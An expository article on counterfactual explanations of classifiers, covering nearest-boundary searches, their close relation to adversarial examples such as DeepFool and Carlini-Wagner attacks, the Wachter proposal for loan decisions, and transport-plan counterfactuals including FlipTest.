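# Counterfactual explanations of classifiers: local gradient-based and global transport-plan explanations

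## Classifiers, decision boundaries and input gradients

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a classifier to give a different answer. Here, a classifier is any program that sorts its inputs into classes. For example, a bank may use one to sort loan applications into approved and refused, and a neural network may sort photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. Applicants want counterfactual explanations to learn what would get them the loan, and engineers want them to find out what a network depends on.

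For a refused loan application, the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision might be another £15,000 of income. For a photograph that a network has classified as "not smiling", it is usually a faint scatter of altered pixels that no viewer would notice, and the person in the altered picture is still not smiling. Such pictures are called adversarial examples and are familiar from research on attacks against classifiers.

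One can also ask what each case would look like as a member of the other class. For the photograph, a good answer would be much the same face with the corners of the mouth raised. For the applicant, it would be someone like the people the bank lends to, who may differ from the applicant in income, age and debts at once. Describing the applicant as a successful borrower requires knowing what successful borrowers are like, whereas finding the smallest change that flips the decision requires only the classifier and the one input.

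### Scores and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, as its input x. The features of a loan application might be an income and a debt, while those of a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image are its 784 brightness values. The classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) from these features. When there are only two classes, the sign of the score gives the class.

Suppose that a bank, much simpler than any real one, scores applications by

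f(x) = 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt − 15,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends when the score is positive. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000 has the score 18 − 12 − 15 = −9, and the bank refuses. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with score zero, where the predicted class changes. For this bank it is a straight line in the plane of incomes and debts, and a person who owes £15,000 reaches it at an income of £45,000. For a neural network that classifies images it is normally a curved surface in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels, which nobody can draw.

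Finding the "least" change requires a distance between inputs. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Raising the applicant's income to £45,000 and leaving the debt alone is a change of length 15. Earning £5,400 more and owing £7,200 less also reaches the boundary, with a shorter length of √(5.4² + 7.2²) = 9. Another option is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which gives this mixed change a length of 12.6. The least change is then to pay off £11,250 of debt and leave income alone, which has length 11.25. The choice of distance therefore changes the advice, even though the bank and the applicant are the same.

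### Gradients and saliency maps

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to the input's features. It points in the direction of the score's fastest increase. For the bank's score it is (0.6, −0.8) at every input, so another thousand pounds of income adds 0.6 to the score and another thousand of debt subtracts 0.8. The applicant's shortest Euclidean route to the boundary, (5.4, −7.2), follows the gradient because it equals 9 × (0.6, −0.8).

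That agreement depends on the score being linear. The single-feature score f(x) = x² − 4, for example, has its boundary at x = 2 (for positive x). At x = 3 the score is 5 and the gradient is 6, so a linear extrapolation puts the boundary 5/6 away, at about 2.17. This step falls short because the slope decreases as x moves from 3 towards 2. A gradient describes the score near the input where it is computed, and how far that description holds depends on the function.

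A saliency map is the input gradient with the signs removed, shown as an image, so that a pixel stands out if a small change to it would change the score a lot in either direction. For the bank, the "map" would be the pair (0.6, 0.8). This shows that a pound of debt affects the score more than a pound of income, but no longer shows that the applicant should reduce debt and increase income. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced saliency maps for individual images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They also found that a map could provide the starting point for an image-segmentation algorithm, which removed the need to train a separate network to find the object.

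*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) describes the gradient maps of a standard network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection as sparse and uninformative, with the strongest pixels often outside the subject. These maps may still be faithful. An explanation is faithful if it is true to how the classifier behaves, whether or not it looks sensible to a person, and the network's score may be most sensitive to pixels in the background.

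### Functions that cannot change too fast

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs x and z differ by no more than the distance between the inputs: |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖. The bank's score is 1-Lipschitz under the Euclidean distance because its gradient has length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 everywhere.

If the score f is 1-Lipschitz, |f(x)| is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest change of class. Our applicant has a score of −9 and needs to reach zero. A move of any given length can raise the score by at most that length, so no application less than 9 away can succeed. Multiplying the bank's formula by ten leaves every decision unchanged, but the applicant's score becomes −90 while the boundary is still 9 away, so the bound no longer holds. Halving the original formula keeps it 1-Lipschitz and gives a score of −4.5. The bound is then true but weak, since it rules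 out a successful application only within 4.5, although there is none within 9. This can happen because the 1-Lipschitz property limits how steep the score can be without requiring it to reach that limit.

Ordinary neural networks have no useful limit of this kind. A network applies its layers in sequence, and each layer can make the whole network steeper. Serrurier and colleagues point out that the steepness can become arbitrarily high. The simplest remedy is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz too.

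### From Lewis's nearest world to the refused loan

The idea of explaining by the smallest departure from the facts is older than machine learning. Philosophers had long wanted to know what makes a sentence like "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" true when nobody struck the match. David Lewis's 1973 account considers the possible worlds in which the match is struck and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. In those worlds the room contains oxygen, as it does in ours, so the match lights. Roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule, a counterfactual is true if and only if its second half holds in all the most similar worlds where its first half holds. Credit for the idea usually goes to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who published a similar analysis in 1968, though the encyclopedia quotes an earlier statement by Todd from 1964.

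Lewis allowed that there may be several nearest worlds, or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives his example of a line one inch long. However much longer we imagine the line, we could imagine an excess half as large, so no world in which it is longer is the nearest to ours. The same problem arises with the bank. At an income of £45,000 the applicant's score is exactly zero and the bank does not lend. It would lend at £45,001, but also at £45,000.50, and there is no smallest increase that would be enough. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts differences below some threshold do not count, and a bank that works in whole pounds has such a threshold. With continuous features, it is more convenient to treat the point on the boundary as the answer. Ties are harder to dismiss. If the two nearest parts of the boundary are equally far from an input,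 it has two smallest changes, which may suggest quite different actions.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using the nearest possible world to explain automated decisions. Their first example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000 (the applicant above is the same person with a debt added). They wanted explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result next time. A bank can provide this without disclosing its program. Disclosure would not help most applicants anyway, since even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained for a demonstration had 941 weights.

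Wachter and colleagues arrived at this proposal through the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains a person's belief in p if the person would stop believing p were q false. In their example, someone trusts another person more for being a Capricorn. The belief is baseless, but the explanation of it is still correct. I think this is the most important part of the proposal, because it separates how a classifier depends on its inputs from how the world works. The fact that the bank would have lent at £45,000 describes the bank's formula and is no evidence that a higher income makes people repay.

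The proposal relies heavily on this point because it separates how a classifier depends on its inputs from how the world works. The bank's formula would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000, but that is not evidence that a higher income makes people repay.

Wachter and colleagues took their idea from Lewis, whose account relies on an underspecified notion of similarity between worlds. Lewis himself admitted that this was its weak spot, as Freiesleben (2020) recalls in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. For a classifier, a distance function takes the place of similarity, and a bad one produces nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the nearest input with an average prediction.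 Under the plain squared Euclidean distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48 received a counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change relative to that range counted as a short distance. When they divided each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

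As a first choice, they suggested the Manhattan distance with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. Minimizing this distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to put into a sentence. They also thought that several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single nearest one.

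European law has since moved some way towards the proposal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is much weaker than a duty to supply counterfactuals, but the form of explanation is the same.

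### One input at a time, or two classes at once

A local counterfactual is an input that the classifier assigns to a different class and that is as close as possible to the original. It is found using only the classifier, so it may not resemble any real input. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) illustrate this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* with two paths across a decision boundary. The shorter path ends at a combination of features unlike anything in the training data, while a somewhat longer one ends among real cases. The longer path gives a more plausible counterfactual, meaning one typical of real inputs in the target class, whether or not the classifier relies on the features that changed. Many methods add a penalty to the search to favor plausible counterfactuals, but they still treat each input separately.

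A transport plan pairs every input in each class with one or more inputs in the other. The plan is optimal if it minimizes the average cost of moving from an input to its partner. An input's transport counterfactual is the partner, or partners, that the plan assigns to it.

A transport-plan explanation is "global" in the sense that it depends on all the data in both classes. (Elsewhere in the field, "global" often describes methods that summarise a classifier's general behaviour.) If the bank's records gain a hundred new borrowers, the plan may match the refused applicant with a different partner, even though neither the application nor the scoring formula has changed. The local counterfactual would stay the same. An optimal plan minimises the average transport cost, so it can match one applicant with a distant partner if that avoids longer moves for the others.

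There is no obvious reason why the direction to the nearest point of the decision boundary should match the direction to the transport partner. Serrurier and colleagues argue that the two match for 1-Lipschitz networks trained on an objective from optimal transport, and that the input gradient gives this shared direction at the optimum of that training. The two points would still differ, because the nearest boundary point has score zero, while the partner is a member of the other class and normally lies further along the same line.

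## Local counterfactuals and their relation to adversarial examples

A local counterfactual of an input x is an input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among the inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class. When there are more than two classes, people often want an explanation about a particular one. For example, an engineer may want to know what would have made a network classify a handwritten 6 as a 5, even if the nearest input in a different class is classified as a 0. The search then covers only inputs classified as a 5, and Freiesleben calls the result a targeted counterfactual.

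Searching under a condition on the classifier's output is awkward when the classifier is a neural network, so Wachter and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They choose a target score s and look for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′),

where λ is a positive weight. The first term is large while the score is far from its target, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. They solve this for one λ, raise λ and solve it again, until the score is close enough to s. Any optimiser that can train the network also works for the search: training adjusts the weights and holds the data fixed, whereas the search adjusts the input and holds the weights fixed. An optimiser can get stuck at an x′ that beats its immediate neighbours without being the best overall, so they start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional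 explanations.

The loan applicant with a score of −9 illustrates the effect of λ. Let the target be 0 and let d be the squared Euclidean distance. A step of length t along the gradient raises the bank's score by t, so we minimise λ(9 − t)² + t², and the best step is t = 9λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the step is 4.5, which takes the applicant to an income of £32,700 and a debt of £11,400, and the bank still refuses the loan. With λ = 9 the step is 8.1, and with λ = 99 it is 8.91. No finite λ gives the full step of 9, because near the boundary a further step reduces the squared penalty by less than it increases d. Setting a slightly positive target solves this, but the applicant then moves a little further than necessary.

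### The shortest step to a flat boundary

A linear score needs no search. Write f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the input gradient and w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A change δ takes x to the boundary if w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. Any change that reaches the boundary must therefore have a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Equality requires δ to be parallel to w, which leaves exactly one shortest change:

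δ = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖².

For the applicant, this is again 9 × (0.6, −0.8). It stays the same if the bank multiplies its formula by ten, because the score and the gradient's length both grow tenfold.

By the same reasoning, the smallest change under the Manhattan distance alters a single feature, the one with the largest weight. If each feature is first divided by its median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, the change goes to the feature with the largest product of weight and deviation. Suppose that this deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt. Raising income by one deviation then adds 6 points to the score, while reducing debt by one deviation adds only 4. The smallest change is therefore £15,000 more income and no change in debt, so the bank's advice is to earn £45,000. When the amounts were not divided, the advice was to pay off debt.

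### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this step to deep networks. Its algorithm computes the gradient at the current input, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the score were linear, and repeats until the predicted class changes. For the score f(x) = x² − 4, starting at x = 3, the successive inputs are 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001, which approach the boundary at 2. In this example the score stays positive at every step, so a program also has to move the last input slightly further to cross the boundary.

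*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the step for classifiers with more than two classes, where each class has its own score. For each class other than the current one, the algorithm divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between the scores' gradients. The result estimates the distance to that class, and the algorithm steps towards the class with the smallest estimate.

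Repeating the step finds a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classes DeepFool as a heuristic for this reason. For the score f(x, y) = xy − 1 and the input (3, 1), two steps reach about (2.79, 0.36), which is practically on the boundary and 0.674 from the input. The nearest boundary point is about (2.92, 0.34), which is 0.662 away. DeepFool's distance is less than 2 per cent longer than the minimum here, but the difference can be larger when the boundary curves more sharply.

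### Adversarial examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard wanted to measure how small a change would make an image network misclassify a picture, not to explain the network's decisions. They studied this because Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that alterations no person could see made networks misclassify pictures with confidence. Over the next few years, other researchers printed altered pictures and photographed them with cheap cameras, and networks still misclassified them. One group 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle.

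An adversarial example must be close to the original input, and the network must misclassify it. Freiesleben shows a handwritten 0 surrounded by stray dots that a network classified as a 5. A person still reads it as a 0, so the classification is wrong. If the altered image had looked like a 5, the classification would have been correct and an attacker would have gained nothing.

Researchers disagreed about why adversarial examples exist, and Freiesleben lists the main positions. Szegedy and colleagues thought they lie in regions where real data rarely fall. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary is tilted and lies close to the real data. Ilyas and colleagues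 argued in 2019 that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that people do not use. If they are right, an adversarial change that looks like noise to a person carries information about what the network learned from its data.

### Running attacks and counterfactual searches side by side

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared counterfactual methods with adversarial attacks. It paired the penalised search with DeepFool and with Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack. It also paired the counterfactual method C-CHVAE with the "natural adversarial example" attack. Both methods in this last pair use a model of the data to keep their results realistic.

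The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises c × ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′), where c is a weight and ℓ is a loss that falls to zero once x′ is in the wanted class. It differs from the penalised search only in the shape of the penalty. For the bank, with the squared Euclidean distance, the loss is twice the remaining shortfall in score, so the attack minimises 2c(9 − t) + t² for steps t up to 9. The best step is t = c for c below 9 and t = 9 for larger c. The attack therefore reaches the boundary at a finite weight, whereas a search with the squared penalty does not.

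On a linear score, then, all three methods move the input along the gradient and can differ only in how far they go. DeepFool goes to the boundary in one step. The Carlini–Wagner attack goes to the same point if c is large enough, and the penalised search with a target score of 0 approaches it as more weight falls on the score. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove the equivalence in a slightly different way, and their algebra contains a slip. They put λ on the distance instead of on the score, which makes the step

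δ = (s − f(x)) × w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

This reaches the target only as λ approaches zero. The paper's simplification of the expression mistakenly drops a factor of 1/λ and gives an "optimal" value of λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1). This formula divides by zero for the bank, whose gradient has length 1. The conclusion still holds because the outputs coincide in the limit.

The equivalence between C-CHVAE and the natural attack is simpler. Both search for the smallest change in a data model's internal coordinates that flips the class. If they use the same data model and every feature is free to change, the two problems are identical.

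Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far apart the outputs can be when the weights are not ideal. For the penalised search compared with either attack, the bound is the length of the gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on λ, the distance between score and target, and the attack's step. They interpret this to mean that the outputs are more alike for inputs near the boundary. But the bound can be extremely loose. For the bank's applicant with λ = 0.01, the penalised search ends 0.09 short of DeepFool's answer, while the bound allows a difference of 891. Almost all of the 891 comes from allowing for movements at right angles to the gradient, which neither method makes. For the two methods with a data model, the bound is the sum of the distances the searches moved in the model's coordinates, multiplied by the maximum rate at which the features change with those coordinates.

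They tested these results on three tables of personal data. The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants and concerns release on bail, and German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. Accuracy ranged from 71 to 85 per cent. They then changed unfavourable predictions into favourable ones, letting every feature vary to make the comparison between the counterfactual methods and the attacks fair.

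The measured distances are shown only in box plots, without numerical values. None exceeded its bound, and the gap between distance and bound was smallest on German Credit. For the logistic regressions, this is weak evidence because the bounds follow from the algebra whenever the searches work correctly. The result is more informative for the neural networks, whose bounds relied on a linear approximation that could have failed.

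The rank correlations are more informative. For each person, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how the counterfactual method changed them, did the same for the attack, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Data and classifier | Attack | Correlation with the penalised search | Correlation with C-CHVAE |
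|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| | DeepFool | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| | Natural | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Adult, neural network | Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| | Natural | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS, neural network | Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| | Natural | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The penalised search agrees best with the gradient-based attacks, and C-CHVAE with the natural attack. On the neural networks, whether a method uses the classifier alone or adds a data model affects agreement more than whether it was designed to explain or to deceive. For logistic regression, exact solutions of the penalised search and DeepFool would lie along the same gradient and correlate perfectly, so the observed correlation of 0.92 presumably comes from noise in how the optimiser ran.

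None of these measurements involves the true label of an altered case. Pawelczyk and colleagues call an output adversarial because an attack algorithm produced it. They also ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. We cannot answer this from their results, because tricking a model means making it give a wrong answer, and identifying a wrong answer requires the true label.

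### From the same search to the same thing

The case for treating local counterfactuals as adversarial examples runs as follows.

1. A local counterfactual is the nearest input that the classifier puts in another class.
2. An attack looks for the nearest input that the classifier puts in another class.
3. With the same classifier and the same distance, the two searches therefore return the same input.
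4. The input that a successful attack returns is an adversarial example.
5. So a local counterfactual is an adversarial example.

A counterfactual is defined as the smallest change to an input that flips the classifier's prediction, and DeepFool searches for exactly that. Other attackers may accept or even prefer a somewhat larger change. For attacks that do minimise the change, it is hard to deny that the two searches are the same. Most of the dispute is about what follows from this, and whether a flipped prediction is enough to make an input adversarial.

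Wachter and colleagues accepted from the start that counterfactuals and adversarial examples come from the same search. They called the smallest change that flips an image classifier "a counterfactual by a different name". They had two reservations. The standard attacks used unsuitable distances, which favoured small changes to very many features over a few changes that a person could grasp. The altered images also seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so not to come from the "possible world" that a counterfactual requires. They concluded that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable explanations until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

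Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reservations. In response to the one about distances, they cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changed a single pixel, often visibly, and made networks misclassify most of the images tested. That change is about as sparse as possible, yet it explains nothing. In response to the one about possible worlds, they cite altered images that still fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed. They add that people live among manufactured images and nobody regards those as impossible.

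The one-pixel attack does show that sparse changes are not sufficient for an explanation. The printed pictures are a weaker reply, because they show only that adversarial images are possible, in the sense that they can exist on paper. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubted that such images are plausible, meaning similar to images that occur without anyone designing them. Browne and Swift concede that there may be some truth in this doubt.

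Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what the features mean to a person. An applicant can understand a change in "income" or "exam score" because these are familiar concepts, but nobody would recognise the redness of one pixel as a reason for calling a picture a building. They also stress that an explanation can reveal a fault in the classifier. If a hiring program would have accepted the same candidate with a different gender, that counterfactual explains the decision and also gives a reason to overturn it.

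The law-school network from the first counterfactual experiments fits this well. When the search could give race any numerical value, it returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which describe nobody. After Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white. Anyone can see what that reveals about the network. If the column had carried no name, the same numbers would have been just as true of the network and would have told the reader nothing. (A counterfactual that leaves race alone does not clear the network, since it describes only some of the ways in which the decision depends on the facts.)

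For networks that work on pixels, Browne and Swift hope for counterfactuals in terms of the network's internal units. One such explanation might be that the network would have classified the image as a car if a unit that normally responds to hubcaps had been more active. The obstacle in 2020 was that few units had such a clear meaning. Researchers had found one that responded to balls from several sports, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

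### Whether the new answer has to be wrong

Freiesleben disagrees that the meaningfulness of the changed features separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. In one of his examples, a loan applicant finds out that the bank's program is sensitive to the number of pets, which nobody checks. She claims to have two more than she does, and the program grants the loan. This is an attack, even though all the features on the form are meaningful. Conversely, he cites methods that seem to produce sensible counterfactuals for images without first finding out what the network's internal units mean.

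By his own criterion, an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true label, while a counterfactual need not be. To show that the concepts differ, he imagines a classifier that assigns the correct class to every image that has one. This classifier has no adversarial examples, but it still has plenty of counterfactuals. Given a picture of a 3, for example, the search might return a similar-looking 9, which the classifier correctly labels as a 9.

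The thought experiment works as a conceptual argument, because one conceivable case is enough to refute an identity. It refutes the premise that whatever a successful attack search returns is an adversarial example, since the same search run on the perfect classifier returns a correct 9. It doesn't show how often the two concepts differ for real classifiers. A defender of the identity could accept the thought experiment and reply that every actual image network has had many errors close to its correct answers.

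Many possible images, such as a blot halfway between a 3 and a 9, have no correct class, and the thought experiment does not specify how the perfect classifier labels them. The nearest image to a 3 that it labels differently might therefore be such a blot instead of a clean 9. Freiesleben would not call the blot adversarial, because he applies the term only where a true label exists, but it would still be a poor explanation. The absence of errors guarantees only that the counterfactual is not plainly still a 3.

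Freiesleben adds a second, lesser difference. An adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input for the attacker's purpose, and inputs further beyond the boundary often work better because they are more likely to fool other networks too. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible, or it will include changes that weren't needed to alter the decision. If the bank, whose formula ignores gender, told a refused woman that a man earning £45,000 with her debts would have got the loan, the statement would be true, but she would reasonably conclude that gender had counted. For the same reason, Freiesleben doubts that quick gradient methods from the attack literature are suitable for explanations unless they are guaranteed to find the nearest input, which DeepFool is not.

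The criterion of misclassification is hardest to apply where people most want counterfactuals, such as in loan decisions. Browne and Swift distinguish a prediction, such as "this digit is a 6", from a decision, which creates the fact it states. A bank's program settles whether a loan is refused, so in their view there is no independent truth for the program to get wrong. If so, "approved" cannot be a wrong label and no loan program has adversarial examples, yet the applicant with the invented pets is one. We could instead define the true label as whether the applicant would repay. But the counterfactual applicant on £45,000 does not exist, so we can at best estimate the answer from similar borrowers.

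Freiesleben admits that nobody has a formal account of misclassification that works without true labels. He suggests a causal one, in which a change is adversarial if it flips the decision without justification by altering features that have no causal effect on the outcome. Extra pets would then count as adversarial, but extra income would not. This matches ordinary judgement, but it requires a causal model of repayment, which banks rarely have, and he doubts that causal models are suitable for describing individual pixels.

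### Why the nearest flip is usually an error on images

If an image network has known adversarial examples, its local counterfactuals will normally be adversarial examples too. Suppose an attack moves a picture of a 3 by a distance r, and the network calls the result an 8 although no one can tell it from the original. The nearest image that the network classifies differently is then at distance r or less. A change that small normally leaves the picture a 3, so the network's new answer is wrong and the local counterfactual is an adversarial example. This holds even if DeepFool and similar attacks miss the nearest point, because any successful attack puts an upper limit on its distance. The argument also does not depend on why adversarial examples exist.

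Such small changes were enough partly because images have so many pixels. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, alters each pixel by 1/28 of the range from black to white. Spread over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph 224 pixels square, it alters each value by about 1/388 of its range, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Turning a 3 into an 8 takes a much larger change. If it means turning 50 white pixels completely black, the change has a length of √50, or about 7. A network whose boundary passes at distance 1 from the 3 thus changes its classification long before the picture has become an 8.

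Nothing in ordinary training prevents the boundary from passing that close. Freiesleben, drawing on Szegedy and colleagues and on Tanay and Griffin, explains that the training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that those of different classes lie far apart. Training determines the network's outputs on and around these images. In the large gaps between them, the network has to extrapolate, and it must still assign every input to one of a few classes. A search for the nearest input in another class looks where training data are missing, close to one real image but far from all images of the target class. The space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the search can find the boundary if it comes close in any one direction.

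It is unclear whether a better distance would help. Freiesleben thinks poorly chosen distances are part of the problem, but doubts they are all of it. The altered images look almost identical to the originals, so they would also be close under a distance modelled on human vision, and the search would still return them. Like Ilyas and colleagues, he suspects that the networks had not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart. If so, fixing the problem would require changing the classifier.

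### Why it often is not an error on tables

Classes commonly overlap in tables with a few meaningful features. Pawelczyk and colleagues include an artificial dataset with two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), each a round cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best possible boundary is the line midway between the centres. For a point at (−1, −1), the nearest point with a different prediction is just past (0, 0), about 1.4 away. Both classes are equally common at (0, 0), so a point just across the line belongs to the newly predicted class about half the time.

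That result holds wherever the classes overlap and a classifier's boundary is close to the best one, because the best boundary runs where the two classes are equally likely. The accuracies on the three real tables are consistent with considerable overlap, but also with poor classifiers. When a loan applicant has only just reached the boundary, a bank that lends to her is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. By contrast, a network that classifies a clear picture of a 3 as an 8 is wrong.

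Freiesleben gives further reasons, which he argues for but does not measure. He says that models of tabular data extrapolate better, partly because their designers can build in what they know. He also says that the features depend on one another in simpler ways, and that distances favouring few changes often leave those dependencies intact. This last point is doubtful in some cases, since a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience differs from a real person in only one or two entries. The law-school search returned negative grade averages, which shows that tables have empty regions too. A counterfactual in such a region has no true label, so it does not meet the definition of an adversarial example, but it is still useless.

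### How far "essentially adversarial" holds

The claim that local counterfactuals are essentially adversarial is close to literally true of the methods. The searches for counterfactuals and adversarial examples share an objective, give the same answers on linear scores, and ranked features in nearly the same order on the small networks that Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues tested. The claim also holds for the results on the standard image networks of the 2010s, because almost any image had a misclassified neighbour that looked the same. It does not hold in general for tabular data. Some tabular counterfactuals exploit an irrelevant feature, others describe a loan applicant who should be approved, and many have no settled true label.

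Whether a local counterfactual is adversarial therefore depends on where the classifier's boundary lies, which the definition of a local counterfactual does not specify. If training could keep the boundary far enough from real images that only a visible change in the right places would cross it, the same search would stop returning adversarial examples.

An adversarial counterfactual can still be faithful to the classifier. If adding a faint pattern to an image of a 3 changes a network's answer from "3" to "8", the new answer is wrong, but the counterfactual correctly shows that the pattern was enough to change it.

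## Counterfactuals from a transport plan between classes

Searching for the nearest input that changes the classifier's prediction can produce an input unlike any real one. A transport counterfactual avoids this because it is a member of the other class.

### Plans, costs and maps

If class A contains n inputs and class B contains m, each input in A has weight 1/n and each input in B has weight 1/m, so each class has a total weight of 1. A transport plan, or coupling, is a table with a row for each input in A and a column for each input in B. The entry π(i, j) is the weight that moves from input i in A to input j in B. No entry is negative. Each row adds up to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so all the weight in A moves and every input in B receives its full weight. For classes with infinitely many possible inputs, the table becomes a joint probability distribution, and the row and column sums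 become its two marginal distributions.

An optimal transport plan is defined without a classifier, using a cost function c(x, z) that gives the cost of moving one unit of weight from x to z. The cost of a plan is the sum of c(xᵢ, zⱼ) × π(i, j) over all entries, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. If every row has a single non-zero entry, each input in A has exactly one partner, and the plan is a transport map.

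Let class A consist of the numbers 0 and 3, and class B of 4 and 10. The nearest member of B is 4 for both members of A, but a plan cannot send both of them there, because 10 would receive nothing. The two possible maps are 0 to 4 and 3 to 10, or 0 to 10 and 3 to 4. With squared distance as the cost, the first has a total cost of 16 + 49 = 65 and the second 100 + 1 = 101. The optimal plan therefore sends 3 to 10, even though 4 is closer.

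For two points a₁ < a₂ in one class and b₁ < b₂ in the other, the squared cost of the crossed pairing exceeds that of the uncrossed one by 2(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁), which here is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. On a line, the plan with the lowest squared cost therefore always pairs the lowest member of A with the lowest of B, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on. An input's partner thus depends on the rest of the data. If −1 joins class A and 12 joins class B, −1 is paired with 4 and the partner of 0 changes from 4 to 10, although neither 0 nor 4 has moved.

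With the absolute distance as cost, the two maps tie, at 4 + 7 = 11 and 10 + 1 = 11. Any mixture of them also costs 11, because every point moves right and the total distance is therefore the sum of B minus the sum of A. The point at 0 could be matched to 4, to 10, or partly to each, but it moves in the same direction in every case. Serrurier and colleagues train their networks with the plain distance as cost, which helps explain why their claim concerns a direction. In two dimensions, even the direction can be ambiguous when there are only a few points. If class A occupies two opposite corners of a square and class B the other two, both pairings cost the same, but the direction in which each point moves differs by a right angle between them.

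Sometimes no transport map exists. If we add 16 to the original class B, two inputs of weight 1/2 must be matched to three of weight 1/3. Under squared cost, the optimal plan sends two thirds of the weight of 0 to 4 and one third to 10, and it sends one third of the weight of 3 to 10 and two thirds to 16. The transport counterfactual of 0 is now 4 with probability 2/3 and 10 with probability 1/3.

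### FlipTest

The idea of deriving counterfactuals from a transport plan came from research on discrimination. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring program would have treated a female applicant differently had she been a man. Changing the gender on her form reveals nothing if the program ignores that entry and relies on features correlated with gender. Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed using a causal model to infer what her other features would have been, but auditors rarely have one. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) replaced the causal model with optimal transport.

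FlipTest maps the women in the data to men at the lowest average cost. It then runs the classifier on each woman and her counterpart and collects the women whose outcomes differ from their counterparts' into what Black and colleagues call the flipset. The positive part of the flipset contains the women who would be hired while their counterparts would be rejected, and the negative part contains those who would be rejected while their counterparts would be hired. Finally, FlipTest ranks the features by how much and how consistently they differ between the women in each part and their counterparts. Black and colleagues used the squared Manhattan distance as the cost because it gave reliable results, but the procedure works with any other cost.

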